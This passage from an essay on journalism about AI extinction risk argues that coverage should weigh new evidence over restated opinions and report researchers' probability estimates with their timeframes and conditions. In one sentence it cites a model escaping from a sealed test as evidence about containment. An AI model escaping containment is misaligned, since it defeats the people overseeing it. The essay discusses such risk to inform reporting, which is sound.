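The share of stories about a danger can't simply match its probability. The median researcher gave extinction a 5% chance, and existential risk appeared in about 7% of articles reporting a harm, but the similarity is a coincidence. If editors chose stories by expected deaths, extinction risk would fill every front page, because a 5% chance of killing eight billion people equals 400 million expected deaths. They would give it almost no coverage if they chose stories for their newness and the estimate had not changed since last year.

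A more workable standard is to give new evidence more prominence than restated opinions. A model escaping from a sealed test is some evidence about whether people can contain AI, while a researcher's resignation is mainly evidence of how worried that researcher is. The resignation is still worth reporting, especially when colleagues agree, but it is weaker evidence about the danger itself.

Reporters could also stop quoting probabilities without their conditions. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) collects several estimates from that September. Evan Hubinger's figure of more than 10% covered the next decade, while Irving's 50% had no date. Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly gave 70% within three years, assuming no regulation or coordinated slowdown. A headline with the claim that insiders put the risk "as high as 70%" would be accurate but would present a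 conditional warning as an unconditional forecast. The word "doom" can also mean extinction to one expert and a permanent loss of human control to another.

This information need not take much space. A news story could say that Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, sees more than a 10% chance of human extinction within ten years. It could add that the median researcher in a large 2023 survey gave a 5% chance, with no time limit, to extinction or a similarly permanent loss of human power. Readers would then know that Hubinger's view is more pessimistic than most, but that a typical researcher does not consider it absurd.
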